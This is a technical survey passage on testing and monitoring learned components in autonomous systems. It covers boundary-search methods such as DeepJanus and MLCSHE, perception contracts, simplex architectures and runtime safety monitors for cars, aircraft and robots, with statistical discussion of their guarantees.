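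*ROBOGATE* (2026) uses many more runs to simulate two robot arms that pick up and place objects. It varies eight parameters, including friction, mass and the number of obstacles. The first 20,000 runs covered the whole parameter space, with success rates of 33.3 percent for one arm and 74.3 percent for the other. Another 10,000 focused on conditions with success rates from 30 to 70 percent. Conditions with success rates above 70 percent count as "safe", so the safe zone may include some in which the robot fails almost three times in ten.

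Surrogates may reduce testing less on physical robots than in simulation. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a surrogate to real trials of robots that handle objects, using task factors as inputs. When the surrogate chose the trials, characterizing the robots' performance took 20 to 40 percent fewer of them than random testing. That reduction is useful when a person has to reset every trial, but it is a much smaller gain than the hundredfold increase in failures per run for the runway detector. The two figures measure different things, and finding failures is easier than learning how performance varies across the input space.

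### Learned scenario spaces

Some scenarios can't be described by a few fixed parameters. In traffic, for instance, other road users can act differently at every moment, so a run may involve hundreds of choices. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) learn a sampling distribution that depends on the current state. It can make dangerous disturbances more likely when they matter, without describing the whole sequence in advance. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates of failure probability than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

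*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce failures of a driving system from any initial traffic situation. The model generated realistic and varied failures at a simulated four-way intersection. Such a model helps testers find unsafe inputs, but a collection of failures doesn't show that the inputs between them are safe.

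The surrogate can also imitate a whole run instead of predicting only its result. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, on the log from an agent's training. The world model then simulates a proposed test and estimates whether it ends in failure, so the tester can reserve the real simulator for the tests that seem most likely to fail. An agent may behave differently during training than it does afterward, so these predictions still need checking against real runs.

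Another option is to learn the parameters themselves. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) trains a network to compress each crash scenario into a few numbers, which give its position in a latent space. When similar scenarios were grouped in this space, 99 percent matched the most common collision type in their group, compared with 58 percent when the original features were used. A surrogate should be easier to fit in this space because nearby points tend to have similar outcomes.

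However, a region in such a space is harder to interpret than one defined by angle and distance, and any guarantee covers only the scenarios that the network can generate.

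## Simulation studies that search for the boundary

A surrogate locates the boundary indirectly, as the place where its predicted outcome changes from safe to unsafe. Other methods search directly for inputs on the boundary, without modeling the rest of the domain. These methods suit inputs that are hard to describe with two or three parameters, such as the shape of a road.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

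Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't, so the boundary must pass between them. Riccio and Tonella tested the tool on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a car in the BeamNG driving simulator, steered by a neural network from camera images.

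DeepJanus changes a description of the input instead of its pixels. It describes a road as a smooth curve through a series of control points and a digit as a set of pen-like curves, so moving one point usually gives another plausible road or digit. The search works like this:

1. Take an input that the system handles correctly, copy it, and move a control point in one of the copies.
2. Run the system on both and score each run. The car's score is its smallest margin to the edge of the lane, which is negative if it leaves the lane.
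3. Multiply the two scores. A negative product means that one run passed and the other failed, so the pair lies on the boundary. If the product is positive, the search prefers smaller values.
4. Store each boundary pair that differs enough from those already stored. If it resembles a stored pair, keep only the pair whose two inputs are more alike.
5. Mutate the most promising pairs and repeat, favoring pairs unlike the stored ones.

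Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each network. The poor driving network was trained on only one winding road, while the good one was also trained on 30 varied roads. They then counted how many of the failing inputs on the boundary were valid, meaning that the system should be able to handle them. A road was valid if its curves met American highway guidelines, which set a minimum radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. A digit was valid if a person could identify it.

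| System | Failing boundary inputs checked | Valid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Car, good network | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Car, poor network | 229 | 56 (24%) |
| Digits, good network | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Digits, poor network | 90 | 82 (91%) |

The good driving network left the lane almost only on roads that highway engineers should not build, and its one failure on a valid road was within 0.4 feet of the limit. The results for the good digit classifier were less reassuring. It was 99.1 percent accurate on ordinary test images, but people could still read three-quarters of the sampled boundary images that it misread. They were less confident about these images than about the poor classifier's, with an average confidence of 0.46 compared with 1.52 on a scale from −2 to 2.

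The researchers also measured how far the boundary lay from the simplest possible input, such as a straight road. The good network's boundary was farther away in both tasks, but only by a few percent. For the failing roads, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Each pair shows where the boundary passes at only one place, so a tester who wants a region has to interpolate between pairs, with no guarantee of purity. The pairs are also misleading when outcomes vary at random. If every run in some area fails with a probability of 10 percent, whatever the input, two runs there will have different outcomes 18 percent of the time. Those pairs would seem to lie on a boundary that doesn't exist.

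### A boundary for any detector

Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary by the local failure rate instead of by the results of single runs. Their method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), searches for the combinations of driving scenario and detector output that endanger the car, regardless of which detector produced the output.

The system under test was Pylot, an open-source driving system, running in the CARLA simulator. The specification required the car to stay at least 1.5 meters from the vehicle in front. The search generated outputs for Pylot's obstacle detector and passed them to the rest of the system. Seven parameters described the scenario: the road's curve and length, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The generated output contained up to two objects, each described by 11 numbers: its type, the times when it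 appears and disappears, and four coordinates each for its first and last bounding boxes. Interpolation filled in the boxes between them. The search space therefore had 7 + 22 = 29 dimensions.

MLCSHE is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and changes them at random. It evolves scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations of 10. Neither can be scored alone, so the algorithm simulates each scenario with several detector outputs and each detector output with several scenarios. Every candidate gets the score of its best combination. A small archive of varied candidates from each population supplies partners for the next generation.

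To score a combination, the algorithm takes all the simulated combinations within a fixed distance of it and computes a confidence interval for their failure rate, from $l$ to $u$. Sharifi and colleagues placed the boundary at a failure rate of 10 percent, so the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(|u - 0.1|,\; |l - 0.1|\big)}{0.9},$$

and lower scores are better. A low score requires a local failure rate near 10 percent and enough nearby simulations to make the interval narrow.

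The researchers compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and output together as one list of numbers. They ran each method 10 times, with 1,300 simulations per run. At about five minutes per simulation, the experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing. The table shows the average number of distinct boundary points, meaning points at least a tenth of the largest possible distance apart. The second column follows from the score formula, assuming 95 percent intervals.

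| Score below | Nearby simulations needed, at least | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | about 470 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 165 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 35 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

At a threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE found 2.5 times as many boundary points as the genetic algorithm, and two to three times as many when the researchers required the points to be farther apart. The two methods did equally well at the stricter threshold of 0.05, and only the genetic algorithm found any boundary points at 0.03. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm is better at exploiting one specific area. This fits the second column, where a score below 0.03 takes about 470 simulations close together, more than a third of the budget of 1,300.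 No method could have reached 0.01 within that budget.

The loosest thresholds have the opposite problem, because thresholds above about 0.11 can admit places where nothing fails. Thirteen simulations without a failure are enough for a score below 0.15, so the counts in the last two rows may include points deep inside the safe region. A score below 0.10 means that the interval for the local failure rate lies between 1 and 19 percent, so the row for 0.10 is the fairest evidence for MLCSHE.

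The comparison with random search is less informative than it looks. Random points in 29 dimensions are rarely close together, so random search seldom collects the 35 nearby simulations it needs to confirm a boundary point. Its average of 0.5 reflects this difficulty, and it may still have landed near the boundary often.

The search didn't involve a particular detector, so the boundary applies to any detector used in the same position in Pylot. It remains valid after the detector is retrained, whereas a boundary found for a specific network would require a new search. Engineers could use it in a runtime monitor for current and future detectors. The boundary still depends on the rest of Pylot, because the planner and controller turn the detector's output into movement. It also doesn't measure how often a given detector produces dangerous output.

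Some of the made-up outputs may never come from a real detector. Sharifi and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a monitor will never encounter them. However, these outputs use up simulations and count toward the local failure rates, so they could shift the estimated boundary for outputs that do occur.

### Searching only where the component matters

In some scenarios, nothing the detector does can change the outcome. A compositional method by Tommaso Dreossi and co-authors identifies these scenarios first, so that the search can skip them. It replaces the neural network with two simple stand-ins, a perfect component that is always right and a worst-case component that is always wrong. The tester runs the system with each and sorts the scenarios by the two outcomes:

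- If the system fails even with the perfect component, the fault lies elsewhere, and a better network wouldn't help.
- If the system is safe even with the worst-case component, the network's errors don't matter.
- If the system is safe with the perfect component but fails with the worst-case one, the outcome depends on the network.

Only the last group needs a search for network errors. An error found there is a candidate failure because the system may recover from a single mistake, so a full simulation with the real network has to confirm it.

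In a hypothetical simulation, a car follows another that drives at a constant 15 meters per second. The following car starts at 10 to 30 meters per second with a gap of up to 100 meters, and each run lasts 10 seconds. With a perfect detector, it slows by 5 meters per second every second until the speeds match. If it starts $u$ meters per second faster than the car ahead, it needs an initial gap of $u^2/10$ meters to avoid a collision. With a detector that never sees the car ahead, it needs $10u$ meters to avoid a collision within the 10 seconds. At a starting speed of 25 meters per second, these gaps are 10 and 100 meters.

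Over the whole rectangle of speeds and gaps, the car crashes in 6 percent of scenarios even with perfect detection and is safe in 50 percent even when it detects nothing, so the search for detector errors can concentrate on the remaining 44 percent. The runs with the stand-ins also take little compute, because they can use the true positions from the simulator instead of camera images.

The method depends on the assumed worst-case component being at least as dangerous as any real one. A blind detector never makes the vehicle brake, but a detector that reports a nonexistent car could make it brake hard in front of a truck. A scenario that is safe with the blind detector may therefore be unsafe with a real one. The tester has to include both missed and false detections, and it isn't always obvious which sequence of errors is most dangerous.

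### From a region to a readable assumption

Engineers who build a component into a larger system need its safe region as a condition they can check, such as "throttle above 0.44". Such a condition, like the proved regions for ACAS Xu, can serve as an assumption about the component's inputs in a larger proof.

Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2020), in *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning*, learn such assumptions from simulations. Their tool, EPIcuRus, works on control software written in Simulink, a language of block diagrams:

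1. Simulate the component on 30 new inputs and record which runs meet the requirement.
2. Fit a decision tree to all the runs so far. Each branch that ends in passing runs only gives a condition on the inputs, and the assumption is that at least one of these conditions holds.
3. Use a model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviors of a model, to test whether the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the assumption.
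4. If it doesn't, return to the first step, for up to 30 rounds. The new inputs lie near the estimated boundary and vary mainly in the inputs that matter most.

One of their examples is the autopilot of a De Havilland Beaver aircraft, which has to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air and can't if the pilot provides too little throttle. A branch of the decision tree required the throttle to be between 0.44 and 0.57 and the pitch wheel to be at 5 or more. The lower throttle limit makes physical sense, but Gaaloul and colleagues note that the upper limit and the pitch wheel condition may be unnecessary. Unnecessary conditions reduce the range of inputs an assumption covers, without making it false. The researchers therefore look for the weakest assumption that guarantees the requirement, although their method may not find it.

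The evaluation of EPIcuRus began with 92 requirements for 11 industrial models. The model checker alone settled 47 of them, because 46 held for every input and one held for none. It couldn't handle another 27, which left 18 requirements on four models. Within an hour, EPIcuRus found a valid assumption for 78 percent of these on average, compared with 65 percent when it chose its test inputs uniformly at random. It found a valid assumption for each of the 18 at least once in 50 runs. The assumptions were short, averaging 5.4 simple comparisons each.

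The four models are a numerical integrator, a standard regulator, a controller for two tanks and a finite-state machine that switches on an autopilot, and none appears to contain a neural network. EPIcuRus also isn't a black-box method, because the model checker needs access to the model. Even with that access, the researchers accept a result of no violation up to some time limit, so some assumptions may be proved only for that period. With a true black box, new random runs inside the region would have to replace the model checker, and they would give a guarantee about purity instead of a proof.

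A decision tree of this kind can compare an input only with a constant. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) removes this restriction by evolving formulas, so an assumption can relate several signals, for example by limiting their sum. Its evaluation used an industrial microsatellite, and the engineers who built it helped assess the learned assumptions.

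### Perception contracts

Assumptions like these don't work for camera images, because nobody can write useful limits on individual pixels. Perception contracts, which Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed, limit the network's output instead. For every true state $x$, a contract gives a set $M(x)$ of values that the perception network may report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

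- **Conformance:** in every environment under consideration, the value that the network reports at $x$ lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if it acts on any value in $M(x)$ at every step.

If both hold, the system is safe in those environments. A landing aircraft might tolerate a position error of 20 meters far from the runway but only 2 meters just before touchdown. In the compositional method, a perfect component corresponds to a set containing only the true value, and a worst-case component to a set containing every value. A contract describes how much error is acceptable between these two extremes.

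Correctness depends on the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, for which engineers usually have equations, while conformance depends on the network, which they can test as a black box. A larger $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, start with correctness. They studied a simulated electric car that uses the network LaneNet to estimate its position and heading in the lane:

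1. Divide the car's states into as many as 160 cells by sideways position and heading.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts what LaneNet will report from the true values. This accounts for any systematic bias.
3. Compute the largest radius around the prediction within which no reported value can make the car's deviation from the lane center grow at the next step.
4. Collect at least 300 simulated images per cell and measure how often LaneNet's output lies within that radius.

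Computing the contract took 7 to 10 seconds per cell. With 160 cells, LaneNet's output lay within the radius more than 90 percent of the time in several of them. This share rose when the researchers used smaller cells or tested on one type of road instead of three. In a second study, of a farm robot driving between rows of crops, the share also rose with smaller cells.

To allow for sampling error, Hsieh and colleagues subtract a margin from the measured share $\hat p$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true share is at least

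$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $N = 300$ images and 90 percent confidence, the margin is 6.2 percentage points, so even a perfect result gives a lower limit of only 93.8 percent. Wilks's formula would give 99.2 percent from the same images. The 90 percent confidence applies to each cell separately, so the limit could be wrong for up to 16 of 160 cells on average.

The results were worst around the center of the lane, where the car is safest. The contract required that the deviation never grow, and almost any error makes a deviation of zero grow. When the researchers required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the center disappeared. Low shares remained in the corners of the map, where the car is far from the center and pointing away from it.

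The controller acts ten times per second, so even with a share of 90 percent, one output per second would on average fall outside the contract. The proof then no longer covers the car, though the car may still stay in its lane. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe.

Li and colleagues work in the other direction with an algorithm called DaRePC, which learns a contract that fits the network's observed errors and then tries to prove that the system is safe under it. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of environments or states and learns a new contract. It continues until it proves the requirement or finds a counterexample, but it is certain to finish only if the contracts become precise enough as the range shrinks. The result is a region of environmental conditions in which the system is safe according to the contract.

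To keep the sampling error below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, they draw

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 1 percentage point and 99.9 percent confidence, this is 34,539. Because the algorithm also fits the contract to these samples, the stated confidence holds only if a tester measures conformance again on new ones.

Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft with 6 state variables that lands by camera from 2,300 meters away, and to a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates. For both, they found environmental conditions under which they could prove that the requirement holds for the contract. For the aircraft, they also found counterexamples, and named a low sun on the horizon as a condition that could make the landing unsafe. Because the network conforms to its contract only most of the time, the proofs don't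 rule out every failure in the conditions labeled safe.

A contract of this kind can't correct errors during operation, because it takes the true state as its input and the vehicle knows only what its network reports. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns the reverse relationship. It maps a reported value to its likely error, so that the controller can allow for it. Miao and colleagues use the set of all states that could have led to the reported value $y$:

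$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

If the network satisfies the contract, the true state must be in this set. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. For example, if the camera network reports a gap of 30 meters to the car ahead and the set contains gaps from 22 to 35 meters, the controller behaves as if the gap were 22 meters. Miao and colleagues learn the set directly from data, using a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

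Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulation on cruise-control systems that use the networks YOLO and LaneNet, in different weather and on different roads. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. With the correction, it stayed safe in 33 of them, or 73 percent, and took 2.8 percent longer on average to complete the corrected scenarios. They attribute the other 12 violations to imperfect conformance, meaning that the learned set sometimes failed to contain the true state.

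## Runtime checks and use in certification

A learned region can also be used while the system is operating. A runtime monitor for the runway detector would repeat these steps throughout an approach:

1. Measure the aircraft's current glide angle and distance from the runway.
2. Check whether that point lies in the learned region.
3. If it doesn't, hand over to a fallback, such as a pilot or an automatic climb away from the runway.

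The check requires almost no computation. For a region made of boxes, the monitor compares two numbers with lists of ranges, and for a surrogate it evaluates a formula. The monitor also has to allow for measurement error. If the measured distance can be off by 0.1 nautical miles, the monitor should accept only points at least that far inside the edge of the region.

The handover is harder, because a fallback needs time to work. The car from the section on systems that act over time needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. If the monitor and the brakes together take half a second to react, the car travels another 10 meters before it starts to slow, so the handover has to begin at least 50 meters from the wall. Even a correct alarm at 45 meters would come too late to prevent a crash.

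### The simplex architecture

Engineers often build such a handover as a simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that isn't fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller often just stops the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't have to be equally capable. For example, a delivery robot can use a neural network to steer through a crowd and a fallback that can only stop the robot.

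The monitor in this design relies on the fallback controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback is certain to bring the system back to normal. The high-performance controller may take any action that keeps the next state in that set, because the fallback can still take over afterward. The safety argument therefore depends on the fallback, the monitor and the region, but not on the neural network.

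A tester who runs the runway detector learns the region where the network works, which is different from the region of attraction, where the fallback works. A monitor that hands over to the fallback when the aircraft leaves the detector's region helps only if the fallback can still handle the aircraft's state.

A monitor can also leave the controller in place and reject or change single actions that would take the system out of the safe region, which is called shielding. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that in filters that adjust the controller's actions, small fluctuations near the edge of the region can switch the correction on and off rapidly. This makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators.

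### Missed dangers and needless handovers

Purity determines how often a monitor misses a danger by accepting an unsafe input, and coverage determines how often it causes a needless handover by rejecting a safe one.

Suppose that a learned region has a purity of 99.5 percent and a coverage of 95 percent, and that 10,000 independent approaches enter it. If operation matches the sampling, the monitor will accept about 50 unsafe approaches, though chance alone would move that number between roughly 36 and 64. The other 9,950 approaches are safe, but they are only 95 percent of all safe approaches, so the monitor will also have rejected about 520 safe ones.

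A certificate of 99.5 percent purity means the tester should expect at most 50 unsafe approaches in 10,000. The region may be safer than that, because the certificate is a lower limit. To expect no more than one unsafe approach in 10,000, the tester has to certify a purity of 99.99 percent, which takes about 69,000 safe runs at 99.9 percent confidence. If unsafe inputs come up three times as often in operation as in the sample, the limit of 50 rises to 150.

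The calculation counts each approach once, even though a monitor that checks ten times per second makes hundreds of checks on the way to the runway. This is because consecutive images are so alike that the detector tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

### Classifying states with a neural network

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues train a small neural network as the monitor. It predicts from the system's current state whether the system could reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. For training data, they sample states and label each one with a simulator or with a program that can prove whether an unsafe state is reachable. The trained network checks a state in about a millisecond.

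They tested the method on six computer models, including a quadcopter, a cruise control and a helicopter with 29 variables. The following results are for a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, tested on 10,000 new states:

| Model | Training states | Correct | Missed dangers, share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 20,000 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
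| Quadcopter | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Nerve cell | 20,000 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Helicopter | 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 0.04% |
| Engine and transmission | 1,000,000 | 99.25% | 0.33% |

In the last column, Phan and colleagues divide the number of missed dangers by the number of all states, not just the dangerous ones, so the figures are easy to misread. A figure of 0.1 percent means that the monitor misses one danger in 500 if half of all states are dangerous, but one in ten if only 1 percent are.

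The researchers tried two ways to reduce missed dangers. The simpler one lowers the threshold at which the network reports danger. The network scores each state from 0 to 1, and the threshold is normally 0.5. For the nerve cell model, a threshold of 0.06 removed every missed danger in the test, while overall accuracy fell by 0.37 percentage points, so needless alarms must have risen by about 0.47 points. That is a good trade if using the fallback causes little disruption. Zero misses among 10,000 states is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.07 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence, and the true rate could be higher if the same states were used to pick the threshold.

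The other way is to search for missed dangers. A genetic algorithm looks for states that the network gets wrong, the researchers retrain the network on the missed dangers among them, and the cycle repeats until the search finds nothing. For the nerve cell, quadcopter and helicopter, this took five to ten rounds and added few false alarms. But for the engine model, after 150 rounds, missed dangers had fallen only from 0.33 to 0.15 percent, and false alarms had risen from 0.48 to 2.89 percent.

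Phan and colleagues prove that the cycle eventually removes all missed dangers, with high probability, but the proof assumes that the search always finds one if any exist, so a search that finds none does not prove that none remain. Their other check is more useful to anyone relying on the monitor. They keep drawing new states until a statistical test can decide whether the network meets a target, here at least 99.7 percent accuracy and at most 0.2 percent missed dangers. Of six types of classifier, only the three-layer network with sigmoid neurons (a smooth alternative to ReLU) passed on all four models tested, and each decision about it took at most 5,800 states.

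Accuracy also depended on where the test states came from. The cruise-control network had an error rate of 0.86 percent on states that the system would actually visit, about 17 times its rate on uniformly sampled states, even though half of its training data now came from those visits. The engine model's network made no errors on visited states, presumably because the engine spends its time in states that are easy to classify. In both cases, average accuracy over the whole state space poorly predicted accuracy on the states visited. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017), which describes an earlier version of the method, proposes measuring accuracy separately in different parts of the state space, so that operators know where they can trust the monitor. It also notes that the system can be a black box if it is deterministic and someone can determine the outcome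 from each sampled state.

### Forecasting a safety measure

A driving or taxiing system usually has a safety measure, such as its distance from the center line, that shows how close it is to danger. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) presents a monitor that forecasts a probability distribution of this measure for each of the next three seconds. The monitor treats the learned component as a black box and bases its forecast on the component's recent outputs, recent values of the safety measure, and fixed conditions such as the weather.

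How readily the monitor warns then depends on which quantile of the forecast it uses. With the median, it warns when a violation is more likely than not. The 0.995 quantile is the value that the safety measure should stay below with 99.5 percent probability, so a monitor that uses it warns even when a violation is very unlikely.

In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway while a network estimated its distance from the center line using camera images. One requirement limited that distance to 5 meters and another limited the heading error. The researchers compared four forecasting networks, and a transformer model did best:

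| Requirement | Forecast used | Missed violations | False alarms | Violations predicted | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Median | 729 | 348 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance | 0.995 quantile | 17 | 4,026 | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Heading | Median | 867 | 345 | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | 0.995 quantile | 154 | 4,809 | 93.2% | 30.8% |

With the cautious setting, the monitor raised a similar number of false alarms for both requirements. These made up most of the heading warnings but less than half of the distance warnings, because heading violations were about 20 times rarer in the data. A system that is fit for use should violate its requirements far less often than this one violated either requirement, so an even larger share of its warnings would be false. Crews who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

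The second test used much less data and simulated a car that had to stay in its lane. Using the cautious forecast instead of the median cut missed violations from 56 to 2 but raised false alarms from 13 to 97.

Sharifi and colleagues chose a three-second forecast because a person needs at least that long to take over a vehicle moving at 30 miles per hour. But a driver warned three seconds ahead would get control at about the moment of the violation, too late to prevent it. An automatic fallback could use most of the three seconds, but a human driver would need a longer forecast, and forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they go.

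### Extrapolating the recent motion

Both of these monitors have to be trained. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, avoid training by extending the system's recent path into the future. Their monitor keeps the last few measured states, taken at intervals of $\tau$, and estimates the speed and acceleration from the differences between them:

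$$\nabla x_0 = \frac{x_0 - x_{-1}}{\tau}, \qquad \nabla^2 x_0 = \frac{\nabla x_0 - \nabla x_{-1}}{\tau}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the latest measurement and $x_{-1}$ the one before. The monitor puts these estimates into a Taylor polynomial, which predicts the state $s$ seconds from now:

$$\hat{x}(s) = x_0 + \nabla x_0\, s + \frac{\nabla^2 x_0}{2}\, s^2 + \dots$$

Suppose a braking car is 30, 21 and 14 meters from a wall at three successive seconds. The last two measurements give an estimated speed of 7 meters per second. A monitor that uses speed alone predicts a crash in two seconds. A monitor that also uses acceleration predicts a distance of $14 - 7s + s^2$ meters after $s$ seconds, which never falls below 1.75 meters, so it raises no alarm. If the car keeps braking at the same rate, it will stop 5 meters from the wall. The second prediction is too pessimistic because 7 meters per second is the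 average over the last second, and the car is already moving more slowly than that. With measurements every hundredth of a second, this error almost vanishes.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a limit on the prediction error that holds only if the motion is smooth and there are known bounds on how sharply it can change. The limit also grows quickly with the length of the forecast.

They compared their monitor with time to collision, a standard measure that uses speed alone, on a simulated racing car that had to stay half a meter from the edge of the track. Some of the car's controllers followed a planned path, and others steered toward the widest gap.

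| Controller | Forecast | Monitor | Dangers missed | False alarms, share of safe moments | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.5 s | Taylor | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.50 s |
| Path | 0.5 s | Speed alone | 4.6% | 4.2% | 0.47 s |
| Path | 1 s | Taylor | 0.9% | 9.9% | 0.97 s |
| Path | 1 s | Speed alone | 13.0% | 23.6% | 0.84 s |
| Gap | 0.5 s | Taylor | 0.7% | 5.4% | 0.47 s |
| Gap | 0.5 s | Speed alone | 19.2% | 1.8% | 0.39 s |
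| Gap | 1 s | Taylor | 0.3% | 26.2% | 0.98 s |
| Gap | 1 s | Speed alone | 8.9% | 19.8% | 0.91 s |

The Taylor monitor missed far fewer dangers than the standard measure in every setting, but it raised more false alarms for the gap controllers, whose motion is less smooth. Doubling the forecast to one second multiplied its false alarms by about five for the gap controllers and seven for the path controllers. Even one second is short for some fallbacks, since the car that brakes from 20 meters per second needs four seconds to stop.

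None of the racing controllers was a neural network, but the method doesn't depend on what is inside the controller. The researchers also simulated an F-16 that had to stay within a range of altitudes, and again report fewer false alarms than with speed alone. Those results are hard to interpret because the two monitors correctly warned of different numbers of dangerous moments, yet neither is listed as missing any.

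### A trial on a physical robot

The monitor tests described so far took place in simulation. Jäger and colleagues put a simplex architecture on a real wheeled robot that had to follow a path and stay within 1 meter of it, as a delivery robot on a sidewalk would. They computed the fallback's region from simplified equations for the robot's motion instead of learning it from sampled runs. The computation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller.

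Every 0.05 seconds, the robot's monitor predicts where the main controller's proposed action would take the robot and checks whether the fallback could still recover from there, given how sharply the path is curving. If not, the fallback takes over until the robot is close to the path again. The researchers repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering to provoke interventions.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the region, looking one cycle ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters in 4,000 runs. The real robot did much worse. Adding up the trials on circular paths, across three curvatures and three fallback setups, gives these totals:

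| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1-meter limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the robot needed more room than the computed region allowed. A more detailed simulator predicted most of this. It showed violations for look-aheads up to 0.25 seconds and none at 0.5 seconds, but the real robot broke the limit three times at 0.5 seconds. All three violations came from the setup that could switch between two versions of the fallback. A region learned from simulator runs would have similar errors, since it can be no more accurate than the simulator.

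Seventy interventions without a violation is also a small sample. If they were independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate of such interventions is at least about 96 percent.

In the final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. The robot drove an urban test track three times with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Outside the start and end of the track, the fallback controller took over once per run, for about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 meters of the path. The test used a real neural controller on a physical robot, but three interventions are very few, and the runs don't show whether the network would have left the 1-meter band without the fallback.

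The monitor itself was fast enough. Over 81,749 cycles, its decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available.

The trial supports the simplex design more than it supports learned regions. None of these studies tested a region learned from samples as a monitor on a physical vehicle or robot.

### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor checks only the quantities it measures. If the runway detector's region covers only glide angle and distance, the monitor cannot distinguish an approach into a low sun from one at noon. A tester could add the sun's position to the region, but some conditions, such as a smear on the lens, have no instrument to measure them.

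Faulty sensors are worse, because they can make an unsafe state appear to be inside the safe region. The forecasting monitor for the taxiing aircraft needs the true distance from the center line, which Sharifi and colleagues take from satellite positioning. If that position drifts, so do the monitor's history and forecast. Taking the distance from the camera network would be no better, since the monitor would then be checking the network against its own output. The monitor needs a source of information that is unlikely to fail at the same time and in the same way as the component it checks.

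Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, deal with a milder version of the problem. Their method checks a system's log after the fact, when some records are missing and the others give only a range for each value. It generates random runs of the system, keeps those that pass through every recorded range, and checks whether any of them was unsafe. To conclude that at least a fraction $c$ of the possible runs were safe, it needs $K$ safe ones in a row, where

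$$\frac{1 - c^{K+1}}{c^{K+1}} \ge B.$$

The Bayes factor $B$ sets how strong the evidence has to be. With $c = 0.99$ and $B = 100{,}000$, the method needs 1,145 runs, almost exactly what Wilks's formula gives for $\delta = 1/B$. Ghosh and André assume that every recorded range contains the true value. This holds for ordinary sensor noise if the ranges are wide enough, but not for a sensor stuck at one reading. Every run reconstructed from a stuck sensor's readings would agree with the false record, so the method could report with high confidence that a dangerous journey was safe.

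The safe region comes from runs of one version of the system, so it does not account for later updates. After an update, the tester can keep the region and certify it again with new random runs of the updated system.

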